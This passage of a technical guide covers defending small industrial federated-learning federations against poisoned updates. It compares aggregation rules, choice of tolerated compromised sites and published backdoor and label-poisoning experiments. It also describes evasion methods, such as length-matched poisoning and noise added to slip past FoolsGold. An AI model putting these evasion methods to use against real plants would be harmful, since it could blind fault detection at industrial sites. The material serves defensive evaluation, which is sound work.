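The guarantee behind mixing is weaker for a small federation. Allouah and colleagues describe a rule by a number $\kappa$, where the squared error of one round is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Mixing changes this to at most

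$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

With one corrupted plant in a hundred, the fraction is 0.08, which is a large improvement. With one in ten, it is 0.89, and the guarantee improves only if $\kappa$ was already above 8.

Neither method reliably restores a single odd plant. The next table uses the same nine honest plants, whose mean is 1.22, and varies what the tenth sends. The server allows for one corrupted plant throughout. Centred clipping starts from a reference of 1.0 and has a limit of 0.5.

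| Tenth plant | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Mixing, then trimmed mean | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Sends 3.0 | 1.40 | 1.275 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Sends −19 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Sends −0.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Mixing gives the exact honest mean against the crude attack, because −19 is further from the eight similar plants than 3.0 is. Against −0.5 it does worse than the trimmed mean alone, because the eight similar plants are closer to the attacker than to the odd plant, so their averages include the attacker's value and leave out the honest 3.0. With no tenth plant, the odd plant is the most distant, and mixing removes it more thoroughly than trimming. A rule that can discard any one plant will tend to discard the odd one. Mixing and bucketing work best when the differences are spread over many plants.

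### When the plain mean does better

If an intruder can only falsify labels, the plain mean may be the better choice. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied corrupted clients that have some false labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. In many classifiers, the size of the readings limits the size of the gradient, so a false label can't produce the arbitrarily large update that is the usual reason to avoid the mean.

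Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and $\xi$ the greatest distance for an honest client. Peng and colleagues proved that the lasting squared error under the mean is of order $\delta^2A^2$. A robust rule's error depends on $\xi$ instead, since that is what the rule may wrongly discard. When the plants differ so much that $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, the errors are of these orders:

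- mean: $\delta^2\xi^2$
- trimmed mean: $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$
- centred clipping: $\delta\xi^2$

With one corrupted client in ten, and ignoring constants, these come to 0.010, 0.016 and 0.1 times $\xi^2$. No method can improve on the mean's order here. In the odd-plant example, if false labels can pull the tenth plant's update down to 0 but no further, the plain mean is 1.10, which misses the honest mean by 0.12. The trimmed mean is 1.0 and misses by 0.22, because it discards the honest 3.0 along with the false 0.

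Their experiments had ten clients, one of them poisoned, and the results depended heavily on how much the clients' data differed. When a simple digit classifier learned from clients with similar data, the mean was clearly the worst rule. With moderately different data, two other robust rules did best. When each client held only one digit, the mean did best and the trimmed mean failed completely on the neural networks. In that extreme case, the poisoned client held every training image of its digit, so no rule could have taught the model to recognise it.

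A federation of plants is in this situation only if all of the following hold:

- The intruder can change fault labels but not readings, sample counts or the training software. An example is a vendor that measures with its own sensors and runs training on locked equipment, but takes labels from the plant's maintenance system.
- A false label has a limited effect. This is usually true of a fault classifier whose readings pass a range check. A soft sensor trained on squared error needs a range check on laboratory results too, because a false result of 10,000 produces an enormous update.
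- Honest plants differ from the average about as much as a poisoned plant would.

The vendor can check the last condition on trusted records. It computes one round of updates, relabels one plant's faults, and computes that plant's update again. It then compares the new update's distance from the average with the largest distance among the honest updates. Even if the plants pass this check, the server should clip updates and give plants fixed weights, in case the intruder has more access than expected. The theorem also concerns average error. An intruder who relabels one rare fault as healthy running may hardly change that average, yet every plant could then miss the fault.

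### Plants that change

A plant's data also change over time. A pump vibrates differently after an overhaul, and a new feed changes the relation between temperature and purity. Engineers call this drift, and on the server it can look as if an intruder has just taken over the plant.

Alhelou, Singh and Wang, in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, tried two ways of handling drift in a detector of attacks on industrial networks. Their development version checked for drift directly by comparing the distribution of each input at a client with a reference from the original training data. When the two differed enough, the server gave that client less weight, or the client trained for two extra passes on recent data before sending its update. They reported the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks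 caught and has a maximum of 1. Sudden drift at 40 per cent of clients cut the score from 0.837 to 0.689, and these adjustments raised it to 0.819. After gradual drift, they raised it from 0.712 to 0.825.

The version they put on five small computers dropped the drift test to save computing time. The server measures the length of each client's update and flags any that is more than one standard deviation longer than the average. If it flags none, it uses FedAvg. Otherwise it switches to Krum, which, they write, filters "outliers of any origin". Two of the five clients were attackers and two had drifted, with one client in both groups. The average F1 score over four rounds was 0.828.

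This result only weakly supports treating drift and attack alike. The score fell every round, from 0.836 to 0.820, and four rounds are too few to show where it would have settled. The flagging test is also very sensitive with so few clients. Five updates with lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean length of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so the server would flag the longest although nothing is wrong. The test can also miss an attack, because reversing an update's sign leaves its length unchanged. When the server flagged two attackers among five clients, Krum's guarantee did not apply, because it requires at least seven clients.

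For plants, the more serious objection is that Krum removes the information the federation needs after a change. If a plant has permanently switched to a new feed, its new readings are correct, and a rule that filters them out leaves the plant with a model fitted to the old feed. The development version is the better starting point, but reducing a drifted plant's weight causes a milder form of the same problem. Extra local training avoids this because the plant learns its new conditions before the server combines any updates.

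The server's operator can often tell an honest change from an attack without relying on the data, because plants plan overhauls and feed changes in advance. When a plant reports a change, the operator can suspend its updates, let it adapt its own copy of the model in the meantime, and readmit it after someone has confirmed the change from a purchase order or a contractor's report. Confirmation is necessary because an intruder could report an overhaul that never took place. A sudden change with no such record should prompt a security investigation, whether or not the aggregation rule rejected the plant's update.

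### Grouping plants or giving each its own layers

Differences between plants can weaken detection even if no plant is ever compromised. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a detector on industrial and medical device data. The detector caught 99.3 per cent of anomalies when trained on pooled data but only 53.0 per cent when trained federatedly with FedAvg, falling to 29.0 per cent on the medical devices. The federated model still ranked anomalies above normal behaviour almost perfectly, which suggests that much of the problem was the alarm threshold. This is another reason for each plant to set its own threshold.

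Mitra and colleagues found a similar loss in their engine federation, where some operators had seen only compressor faults and others had seen both compressor and fan faults. Averaging the updates of four honest operators gave almost none of the benefit of pooling their data. The two main remedies in the literature are clustering and personalisation.

In clustering, the server groups clients whose updates point in similar directions and trains a separate model for each group. The odd plant no longer has to compete with eight unlike ones, but an attacker has more influence in a smaller group. One corrupted plant is a tenth of a federation of ten, a third of a group of three, and half of a group of two, where no rule can help. An intruder can also choose which group to join by sending updates that resemble that group's. The vendor can prevent this by grouping plants by facts it can verify,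 such as the type of machine or the feed, but small groups remain vulnerable. A small group may therefore do better to share only some parameters with the other plants than to train entirely separately.

A server can also use clustering to look for attackers. *FedCmp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that outlier filters penalise honest clients with unusual data, and that a trusted reference set does the same if it doesn't resemble the clients' data. The second point applies to *FLTrust*, which gives an honest plant a trust score of only 0.17 if its update lies at 80 degrees to the reference. A vendor that uses this rule should therefore include each type of plant in its reference data.

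For each parameter, FedCmp sorts the clients' values into two clusters and gives a vote to every client in one of them. Over many parameters, honest clients with varied data should land in different clusters and collect a moderate number of votes, while calculated false updates keep landing in the same one. The server then splits the clients into two groups by vote count and accepts the larger group.

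The method relies on false updates lacking the variety of updates learned from data, but an intruder who runs the normal training on falsified records produces updates with that variety. The last step also always makes two groups, so as described it would exclude some honest plants even when there is no attacker. That matters little with hundreds of phones, but a federation of nine plants can't spare the excluded ones.

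Personalisation keeps some layers of the network separate for each plant. In the version that Mitra and colleagues tested, all operators share an encoder, the layers that turn raw readings into a compact description of the engine's condition. Each operator also has a private head, the final layers that use this description to estimate the engine's remaining life and warn of faults. Each operator trains both parts but sends only the encoder's changes to the server. This method closed about 70 per cent of the gap in error between training alone and pooling the data. Keeping each operator's model close to the shared one closed 21 per cent, and reweighting the operators closed 10 per cent.

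Mitra and colleagues found that personalisation alone gave no protection against their backdoor. An intruder at one site can't change another operator's private head, but can train the shared encoder to represent a failing engine as a healthy one whenever the trigger is present. Every operator's head then receives the representation of a healthy engine and correctly reports no fault. As with other backdoors, further training on local records would do little to repair this. The shared layers therefore still need a robust aggregation rule, and the plants still differ in the updates they send for those layers.

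## Decide how many compromised sites to allow for

Most robust rules require you to set $f$, the maximum number of corrupted clients they should withstand, before training starts. *Federated Learning* (2021), a review from a signal-processing perspective, notes that the median does not require this.

If $f$ is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds and nothing warns the operator, while setting it too high makes the server discard honest data. With ten plants, a trimmed mean averages eight values when $f$ is 1 but only two when $f$ is 4. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the average of those two is about as noisy as the plain mean of seven plants.

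### Give votes to sites, not machines

Suppose ten sites run 100 turbines and the server treats each turbine as a client. The largest site has 40 turbines, and the others have six or seven each. The operator allows for ten corrupted clients, so the server trims ten values from each end. An intruder at the largest site then sends −19 from all 40 turbines, while the other 60 honestly send +1. Trimming removes ten false values and ten honest ones, which leaves

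$$\frac{30\times(-19)+50\times 1}{80} = -6.5 .$$

The plain mean would have been −7, so trimming achieved almost nothing. The median would still be +1, because the 40 low values are less than half of the 100. But if the honest values varied, the 40 low values would pull the median about one standard deviation below the honest average. An intruder who also took over two of the smaller sites would have a majority.

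The remedy is to average each site's turbines first, so that each site contributes one value. The intruder then controls one value in ten, and trimming the highest and lowest values removes it.

Giving each site one vote reduces accuracy somewhat when all sites are honest, because the largest site supplies 40 per cent of the turbines but gets 10 per cent of the votes. If all the turbines are alike, the resulting mean is about as noisy as an equally weighted mean of 72 turbines. Capped weights recover part of the lost accuracy. With two votes for the largest site and one for each of the others, the equivalent number rises to 83. The server must then trim by votes. To withstand $f$ compromised sites, it must remove at least the combined votes of the $f$ sites with the most votes from each end. For one compromised site, that is two of the eleven votes from each end.

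An operator who bases votes on sample counts has to verify the counts. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes how a client with few records can declare an ordinary number, or one with an ordinary number can declare far more. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that an attacker can copy its own dataset, so proof that the records exist is not enough. Running hours set an upper limit on the count, since a pump that ran for 6,000 hours last year can't have produced more than 6,000 separate one-hour windows.

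Even when each site gets one vote, a few compromised sites can corrupt how the model classifies a rare fault. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with plain averaging on ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, so only one had any 1s. They then added malicious clients that labelled images of 1 as 7. One malicious client made the model read 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2 per cent. Accuracy on the other digits fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

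A federation of ten plants is in the same position if only one has ever recorded a certain gearbox fault. The operator should therefore also count how many plants have their own examples of each fault. If only one or two do, a guarantee based on all ten gives little assurance about that fault.

### Look for duplicated identities

Fung and colleagues also proposed FoolsGold, a defence against an intruder who runs several clients. It assumes that these clients pursue the same aim and so send unusually similar updates.

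1. The server adds up each client's updates over all the rounds so far.
2. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine of the angle between their totals. A cosine near 1 means that the two have pushed the model in nearly the same direction.
3. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest cosine with any other client. An adjustment, called pardoning, reduces the penalty for an honest client that happens to resemble an attacker.
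4. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes each weight $\alpha$ towards 0 or 1 by replacing it with $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+0.5$ and clipping the result to that range.

FoolsGold needs no value of $f$. In one test it withstood 990 malicious clients with only ten honest ones present. It did worst against a single malicious client, which has no other malicious client to resemble. If the server counts each site as one client, an ordinary intrusion produces a single malicious client. Fung and colleagues recommend adding a rule that handles a limited number of attackers.

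Honest sister plants can also lose their influence on the shared model. Suppose two plants with the same turbines and fuel have a cosine of 0.8, while the most distinctive plant's highest cosine is 0.2. Each sister plant starts with a weight of 0.2, which rescaling raises to 0.25. The last step gives $\ln(0.25/0.75)+0.5=-0.6$, which the server clips to 0. The server then ignores both plants' updates, and pardoning doesn't help because their highest cosines are equal.

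FoolsGold did better in experiments than this example suggests. When all the honest clients held the same mix of images, random variation between batches still made their updates differ, and the attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. In a test on network traffic records, however, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client. An intruder who knows the method can also add noise that makes two false updates look different but cancels when the server sums them. For plants, the similarity score is probably more useful as an alarm than as a weight. If two sites with different equipment send nearly the same updates for many rounds, someone should check whether the same intruder has compromised both.

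Hardware can make identities harder to invent. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) describes a scheme in which each device has a security chip that signs a statement of its identity and software before every round. A device whose statement fails the check, or whose update looks abnormal, loses half its trust score. The maximum score is 1 and the minimum for taking part is 0.6, so one failure suspends any device. To return, the device must pass five identity and software checks in a row, which an intruder who only falsifies readings would do easily. The scheme also counts devices rather than sites, so 40 genuine turbines at one site would still have 40 votes. Singh and colleagues tested the scheme with an emulated chip.

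### What small federations can tolerate

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that no rule gives a guarantee once half the sites are compromised. Below one half, the limit depends on the rule. The trimmed mean needs $n \ge 2f+1$, according to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). Krum needs $n \ge 2f+3$, because up to $f$ of the $n-f-2$ neighbours in its score may be false and the proof requires at least one honest one. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault require $n \ge 4f+3$ for Bulyan, leaving at least three values to average for each parameter.

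| Plants | Trimmed mean or median | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The software may not enforce these limits. Mitra and colleagues distinguish between settings where Krum can be computed and those where it has a guarantee. The server can compute it whenever $n \ge f+3$, so with ten plants it would accept $f = 7$, four more than the guarantee covers. Mitra and colleagues state that their own tests, with four clients and $f = 1$, had one client fewer than the guarantee requires.

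The zero for Krum at four plants comes from the original proof by Blanchard and colleagues. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves a weaker result for a slightly altered version of Krum, and this result holds for any $f$ below half of $n$. With four plants and one attacker, the distance between the output and the honest average is at most 2.2 times the largest distance between two honest updates. Averaging the three lowest-scoring updates instead of taking one reduces the 2.2 to 0.74. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proves that Multi-Krum's bounds are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions. These results limit the error of a single round, whereas Blanchard and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the average step improves the model.

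A federation should stay below the limits in the table. With ten plants, Krum's guarantee allows random error in an honest update of up to about a fifth of the true update's length when $f$ is 1, but only about a ninth when $f$ is 3. Differences between plants reduce the margin further. In the earlier soft-sensor example, one plant with an unusually wide temperature range lowered the limit for every rule to just over a quarter of the plants, or two in ten.

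The relevant $n$ is also the number of sites that report in a given round. If two of ten plants are offline, Krum can no longer withstand three attackers, because that takes nine reports. Blanchard and colleagues have the server enter zeros for a missing update. This keeps $n$ at ten, but an honest plant that is offline then counts towards $f$, since the zeros didn't come from its data. Skipping the round is safer.

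Selecting clients at random causes a similar problem. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) finds that the number of clients per round must be set according to the number of corrupted ones. If two of ten plants are corrupted and the server picks five each round, both will be picked in 22 per cent of rounds, but Krum with five clients can withstand only one corrupted plant. A small federation gains little from selection and should use every plant in every round.

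### Whether break-ins are independent

The table gives the largest possible $f$, but the operator still has to decide how many compromised sites to expect. Suppose each of ten plants has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that more than $f$ are compromised is

$$P(X>f)=\sum_{k=f+1}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{10-k}.$$

At least one plant is compromised in 40 per cent of years, and four or more are compromised in about 0.1 per cent. On these figures, an aggregation rule that withstands three compromised plants would fail about once in a thousand years.

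Suppose the plants also share a flaw, such as one in a remote-access product they all use, with a 1 per cent chance each year that an intruder exploits it to compromise all ten. The chance that more than $f$ plants are compromised becomes $0.01 + 0.99\,P(X>f)$.

| Compromised plants allowed for | Chance of more in a year, independent | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 9.5% |
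| 2 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 1.0% |

The shared flaw hardly changes the first two rows, but it makes four or more compromised plants about ten times as likely. With that flaw, raising $f$ from 3 to 4 reduces the risk very little, because the remaining risk comes from an event that no value of $f$ can cover.

The 5 and 1 per cent figures are illustrative, and the results are sensitive to them. If each plant's yearly risk is 10 per cent, four or more are compromised in 1.3 per cent of years even without a shared flaw. If plants find intruders quickly, the yearly count overstates the danger from false updates, because two plants compromised in different months may never send them in the same round.

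A yearly count understates the danger from false records, because they stay in the training set after the intruder has gone. Each plant's 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year becomes 23 per cent over five years. The chance that four or more of the ten plants have been compromised at some point is then 17 per cent, again assuming they have no shared flaw. A federation that trains on five years of history should use the five-year figure unless it can identify and remove the affected records.

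### Intrusions that used one weakness at many sites

Two recent campaigns show that a 1 per cent chance of a common break-in is plausible. They are evidence only about how many sites an intruder can enter at once, because neither was a poisoning attack and the official reports don't mention any shared model.

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber-response teams, calls the attacks "purely destructive". The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating power. At every farm, the device serving as both firewall and remote-access gateway was open to the internet and didn't require a second proof of identity. Many of the controllers and communication devices behind it still had default logins.

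The attackers had reset the gateways, so CERT Polska couldn't recover complete logs and does not claim to know how they got into each one. Some of the devices had known vulnerabilities in the past. The report also says that operators in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several facilities, so one stolen password could have given access to many sites.

Some of the computers that displayed a substation's status had a non-default administrator password. The attackers failed to break it and left those computers undamaged, which suggests how much variety can help.

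The intruders also shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system at a plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). They got in through a private mobile-data network whose settings let any connected device contact any other. The grid operator ran this network, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Record, a security news site, reports that the intruders moved from compromised wind-farm firewalls to a mobile router and from there to a controller with a factory-default login. CERT Polska found that the same misconfiguration was common among Polish organisations with similar networks. A risk assessment would have been wrong to treat a wind farm and a heating plant as independent because they had different owners and equipment.

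The second campaign hit Unitronics controllers, small industrial computers that many water utilities use to run pumps and other equipment. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) says the attackers probably got in through weak passwords and exposure to the internet. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* attributes the campaign to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and says the group had been using default logins since at least 22 November 2023. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, noted that investigators were looking into similar activity in several US states after the attack on Aliquippa's water authority, so that attack was probably not isolated.

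The intruders left a defacement message on the controllers and disabled some of their functions. CISA warns that other companies sell the same controllers under their own brands, so two plants may share a weakness even if their equipment lists show different manufacturers.

These cases are relevant even though someone who can enter 30 sites and destroy equipment has little need to poison a model. A shared flaw may expose only the gateways or the historians, which would give an intruder access to the training data but not control of the machinery. The model may also run at plants that don't have the flaw, and poisoning it would be a way to reach them.

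### From shared weaknesses to a value of f

An operator can turn this into a number in four steps:

1. List what each site relies on to protect its data and training software: gateway model and firmware, remote-access accounts, mobile network, maintenance contractor, and login to the vendor's cloud.
2. For each item, count the sites that a single flaw or stolen password would open. Ask suppliers who really made the equipment.
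3. Choose $f$ from the risk of separate break-ins.
4. Compare $f$ with the largest count from step 2. If the count is higher, change the item, for instance by giving every site its own accounts.

If each plant has a 5 per cent risk of a break-in each year, setting $f$ to 1 for five plants, 2 for ten and 3 for twenty keeps the yearly chance of more than $f$ plants being compromised at roughly 1 to 2 per cent. A trimmed mean can tolerate $f$ attackers in all three cases. Krum can too, under its stricter conditions, but Bulyan can't withstand one attacker among five plants or two among ten.

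Every site will share some items however the operator arranges them, most obviously the vendor's training software, which all the clients run. No value of $f$ protects against a malicious version, so the risk assessment should group this software with the server, and each site should check the vendor's signature before installing an update.

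## Test the scheme with attacks on industrial data

A vendor can measure how well a scheme resists attack by building a trial federation from records it trusts and then attacking that federation. Mitra and colleagues did this with simulated aircraft engines. Their study is the closest published match to a small group of plants, because four operators train in every round and one or two of them are hostile.

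### A backdoor in an engine-life model

The engines come from a NASA simulation that runs each one until it fails. Only the compressor wears out in two operators' fleets, while the other two fleets also have fan faults. The shared model estimates how many flight cycles an engine has left and warns when 30 or fewer remain. The researchers tested the model on 200 engines that no operator had trained on. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.

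In the main attack, the intruder controls one of the operators that have both kinds of fault. They put a false reading from one temperature sensor into some of that operator's records, relabel those records as healthy, and train normally. The attack success rate is the share of test records from nearly failed engines that the model classifies as "not faulty" when they contain the false reading. The researchers also tried cruder attacks, in which the intruder swaps the fault labels or reverses an update and enlarges it.

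| Attack | FedAvg | Median or trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: error in cycles | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| Swapped fault labels: error | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
| Reversed update, doubled: error | 73.60 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
| Reversed update, ten times larger: error | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| The same by two operators: error | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| Backdoor: error | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |
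| Backdoor: attack success rate | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors of the life estimates, averaged over the five seeds. The median and trimmed mean share a column because with four operators both equal the mean of the middle two values.

Under FedAvg the backdoor succeeded in 94.9 per cent of cases, while the error on ordinary records rose only from 16.59 to 16.86 cycles. The fault warnings also looked normal on ordinary records, with an F1 score of 0.891, but the score was only 0.093 on records with the trigger.

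Mitra and colleagues report that the small rise in error was not statistically significant, but their test could not have found a significant difference. With five pairs of runs, the smallest p-value a two-sided signed-rank test can produce is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the rise is better evidence, because 0.27 cycles is well below the standard deviation of 0.84 between seeds without an attack.

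Krum did far better than the other rules against the backdoor, holding its average success rate to 6.4 per cent, but results varied widely between runs. The backdoor's success rate was zero in two of the five seeds. Given the reported standard deviation of 10 points, it must have been about 19 per cent or higher in at least one of the others.

Krum's mean error was 23.81 cycles under each of the three crude attacks by a single operator, because it tended to choose the same honest update for a given seed whatever the attacker sent. The error was about 19 cycles in four of the five seeds and about 41 in the fifth, where Krum chose an honest operator whose update fitted the test engines badly. A vendor that trains only once could release a model with the larger error.

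Krum also worked with two hostile operators out of four, where the other rules failed, but this attack was easy to resist. Each attacker reversed its own honest update and multiplied it by ten. This made the squared distance between the two false updates a hundred times as large as between the originals, so the updates from the two honest operators scored much better.

### More operators and harder conditions

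The researchers repeated the tests with six operators, and then with four operators whose engines fly under six operating conditions instead of one. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in each case. The last column shows the results for Krum combined with personalised final layers.

| Setting | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum | Krum with personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
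| Six operators | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Four operators, harder conditions | 99.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 16.1% | 14.7% |

Under FedAvg, going from four operators to six halved the backdoor's success. But the six operators split the same set of engines as the four, so the intruder had fewer engines to falsify, about 33 instead of 50, as well as a smaller share of the average. We therefore can't tell from this result whether extra plants dilute a backdoor.

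Swapped labels lost their effect even faster as the number of operators grew, raising FedAvg's error by 12.1 cycles with four operators but only 2.1 with six. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect on a federation of 50 organisations, but that result may well not hold for a federation of four.

When two of the six operators sent reversed updates, the error was 84.0 cycles under the trimmed mean, 37.3 under the median and 20.6 under Krum. The trimmed mean failed because the researchers had set it to drop only one value from each end, although two were false. Dropping two from each end would have left the middle two values, whose average is the median, so the error would also have been 37.3, still more than twice the error without an attack.

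The harder conditions weakened every defence. The median and trimmed mean gave almost no protection, and Krum's error with no attacker rose to 23.59 cycles, compared with 20.33 for FedAvg. Conditions vary at least as much at real plants as in this simulation, so the third row of the table is probably a better guide to real plants than the first.

A trimmed mean alone is not enough against this backdoor in a small federation. Mitra and colleagues did not test the trimmed mean with clipping or momentum. Clipping would probably add little, because the intruder trains normally and sends an update of ordinary size. Momentum might add more, but lasting differences between the operators would limit its benefit. A vendor that plans to combine these defenses needs to test them together.

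### What the protection costs

A single model trained on all the pooled records had an error of 13.77 cycles, while the models operators trained alone averaged 17.92. A federation is worth joining if its error falls between these two figures, but with Krum the error was 18.65. On these figures, four operators who need Krum's protection would do better to train alone, which also prevents them from receiving a backdoor from anyone else.

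The researchers conclude that FedAvg gained nothing over separate training either, but they base this on one seed, which gave an error of 17.95. In their attack experiments, FedAvg with no attacker averaged 16.59 over five seeds, which closes about a third of the gap between separate and pooled training. Honest operators did gain something by sharing, and Krum cancelled that gain by discarding three of the four updates.

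Personalisation without Krum left honest operators with an average attack success rate of 63 per cent, about the same as the attacker's own model. The apparent improvement on 94.9 per cent depended on when training stopped. In each run, the researchers kept the model from the round that scored best on the test engines. The attack success rate at the honest operators was 14 per cent in the run stopped at round 11 and 100 per cent in the run stopped at round 45.

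Adding Krum for the shared layers cut the average to 2.8 per cent, with 6.4 per cent in the worst seed. These runs all stopped between rounds 14 and 22, so early stopping may explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because one run without Krum had already reached 60 per cent by round 21. With six operators, the combination was no better than Krum alone.

The combined defence had an error of 17.63 cycles under attack, against 15.79 for personalisation without Krum. Neither figure can be compared with the 17.92 for operators training alone, because the researchers tested each personalised model only on its own operator's kind of engine, which is easier. They also report errors of about 15 and 18 cycles for separate training on the two kinds of engine. If those come from the same kind of test, separate training averaged about 16.5 cycles and beat the combined defence.

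The same mismatch also affects the finding that personalisation closes 70 per cent of the gap to pooled training, which is too high. The share is closer to half when calculated from the approximate figures for each kind of engine. Mitra and colleagues expect combining the two methods to do less harm in a larger network, but they have not tested one.

Several other limits affect how far a plant can rely on these numbers:

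- Only the six-operator test with one attacker meets the condition for Krum's guarantee.
- The trigger stayed the same whatever the defence. The researchers say explicitly that they do not claim protection against an attacker who adapts to it.
- They did not check the trigger against readings from real engines, so they don't know whether an intruder could produce it in service.
- They chose the stopping round on the test engines. They argue that this treats all methods alike, but their own results show that attack success depends on the round, so the choice could favour a method that peaks early.

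### Other industrial tests rank the rules differently

Earlier work on industrial federations mostly used general classification tasks. Mitra and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Li, Ngai and Voigt as the cornerstone benchmark. That study tested the median and Krum on clients with mildly different data. Two other 2026 studies used the same NASA engine data, but each tested only one new defence against one crude attack.

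Krum did better than the trimmed mean in the engine results, but worse in a test on network intrusion detection. Singh and colleagues trained a detector on 100 simulated devices, each with only three randomly chosen classes of traffic. They ran each test five times. The table gives results on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial network traffic, and includes FLAME, a defence that clusters the updates to find backdoors.

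| Rule | Accuracy with swapped labels | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.8% | 87.3% |
| Krum | 82.4% | 45.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 85.1% | 38.7% |
| Geometric median | 87.6% | 22.4% |
| FLTrust | 89.4% | 15.3% |
| FLAME | 90.1% | 12.8% |
| Singh and colleagues' own rule | 93.2% | 8.7% |

In the label test, 30 per cent of devices were malicious. For the backdoor test, the paper gives the share as 20 per cent in one place and 30 per cent in another, for the same results.

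Differences in design could explain the reversal. With four engine operators, Krum had one false update to avoid. With 20 or 30 attackers training on the same backdoor, the false updates probably resembled one another, and Krum tends to select updates that have close neighbours. Even when it selected an honest device's update, that update was based on only three classes of traffic. The 6.5-point gap between the two rules is also fairly small, given standard deviations of about four points. Rules that average many updates, or compare them with trusted data, did much better than either.

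The top result needs more caution. The rule by Singh and colleagues measures which inputs each device's model relies on and compares them with a reference. It removes any device whose similarity score is more than two standard deviations below the average. Honest devices scored 0.89 on average and malicious ones 0.42. If 30 per cent of devices are malicious and the server computes the cut-off from all the scores, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is at least 0.22. The cut-off is then about 0.32 or lower, so a malicious device with a typical score of 0.42 would not be removed.

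The theorem behind the rule uses the standard deviation of the honest devices alone, which a server can't compute without knowing which devices are honest. The rule also gives low-scoring devices less weight, so it may still have limited the attackers. The cut-off would be of little use in a small federation. If two plants in ten have equally low scores, neither can be more than two standard deviations below the average, nor can one plant in five.

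Singh and colleagues deserve credit for attacking their own defence. An attacker who kept the similarity score steady still reduced accuracy by 12.3 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for one who ignored the score. Small changes over 50 rounds escaped detection and reduced accuracy by 7.3 per cent. When 40 per cent of devices colluded, accuracy fell to 78.4 per cent.

A power-grid experiment shows how much adaptation can matter. In *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Zhang and Sikdar (2025) trained a model on ten nodes to classify voltage signals as normal or as one of four kinds of disturbance. The intruder wanted the model to mistake one kind of disturbance for another. As a defence, the server dropped the longest and shortest parameter lists it received, with length measured as for clipping, and averaged the rest.

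An older attack that enlarges its update failed completely against this rule when the intruder held two of the ten nodes. The researchers then designed an attack that keeps the false model's length close to that of an honest one. With the same two nodes, and six nodes training in each round, it succeeded in 77 per cent of cases on average, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 99 per cent. Testing with only the first attack would have made the rule look secure.

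The new attack had no effect with only one compromised node, although the server accepted that node's update in 73 per cent of rounds when six nodes took part. One compromised operator was enough to plant the engine backdoor. The results differ partly because the engine intruder was one of four operators, and partly because the attacks had different aims. Honest nodes had correctly labelled examples of the disturbance that the intruder wanted to disguise, whereas honest engine operators had few or no records resembling the trigger.

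The trimmed mean resisted this attack better. When six nodes took part, the attack's average success rate was 20 per cent with two compromised nodes and 56 per cent with three. When all ten took part, the trimmed mean stopped the attack completely. Zhang and Sikdar also adapted an attack that Fang and colleagues had designed to counter such rules. With three compromised nodes and six taking part, it succeeded in 88 per cent of cases against the trimmed mean and 81 per cent against the rule based on length. With two compromised nodes, it failed against both.

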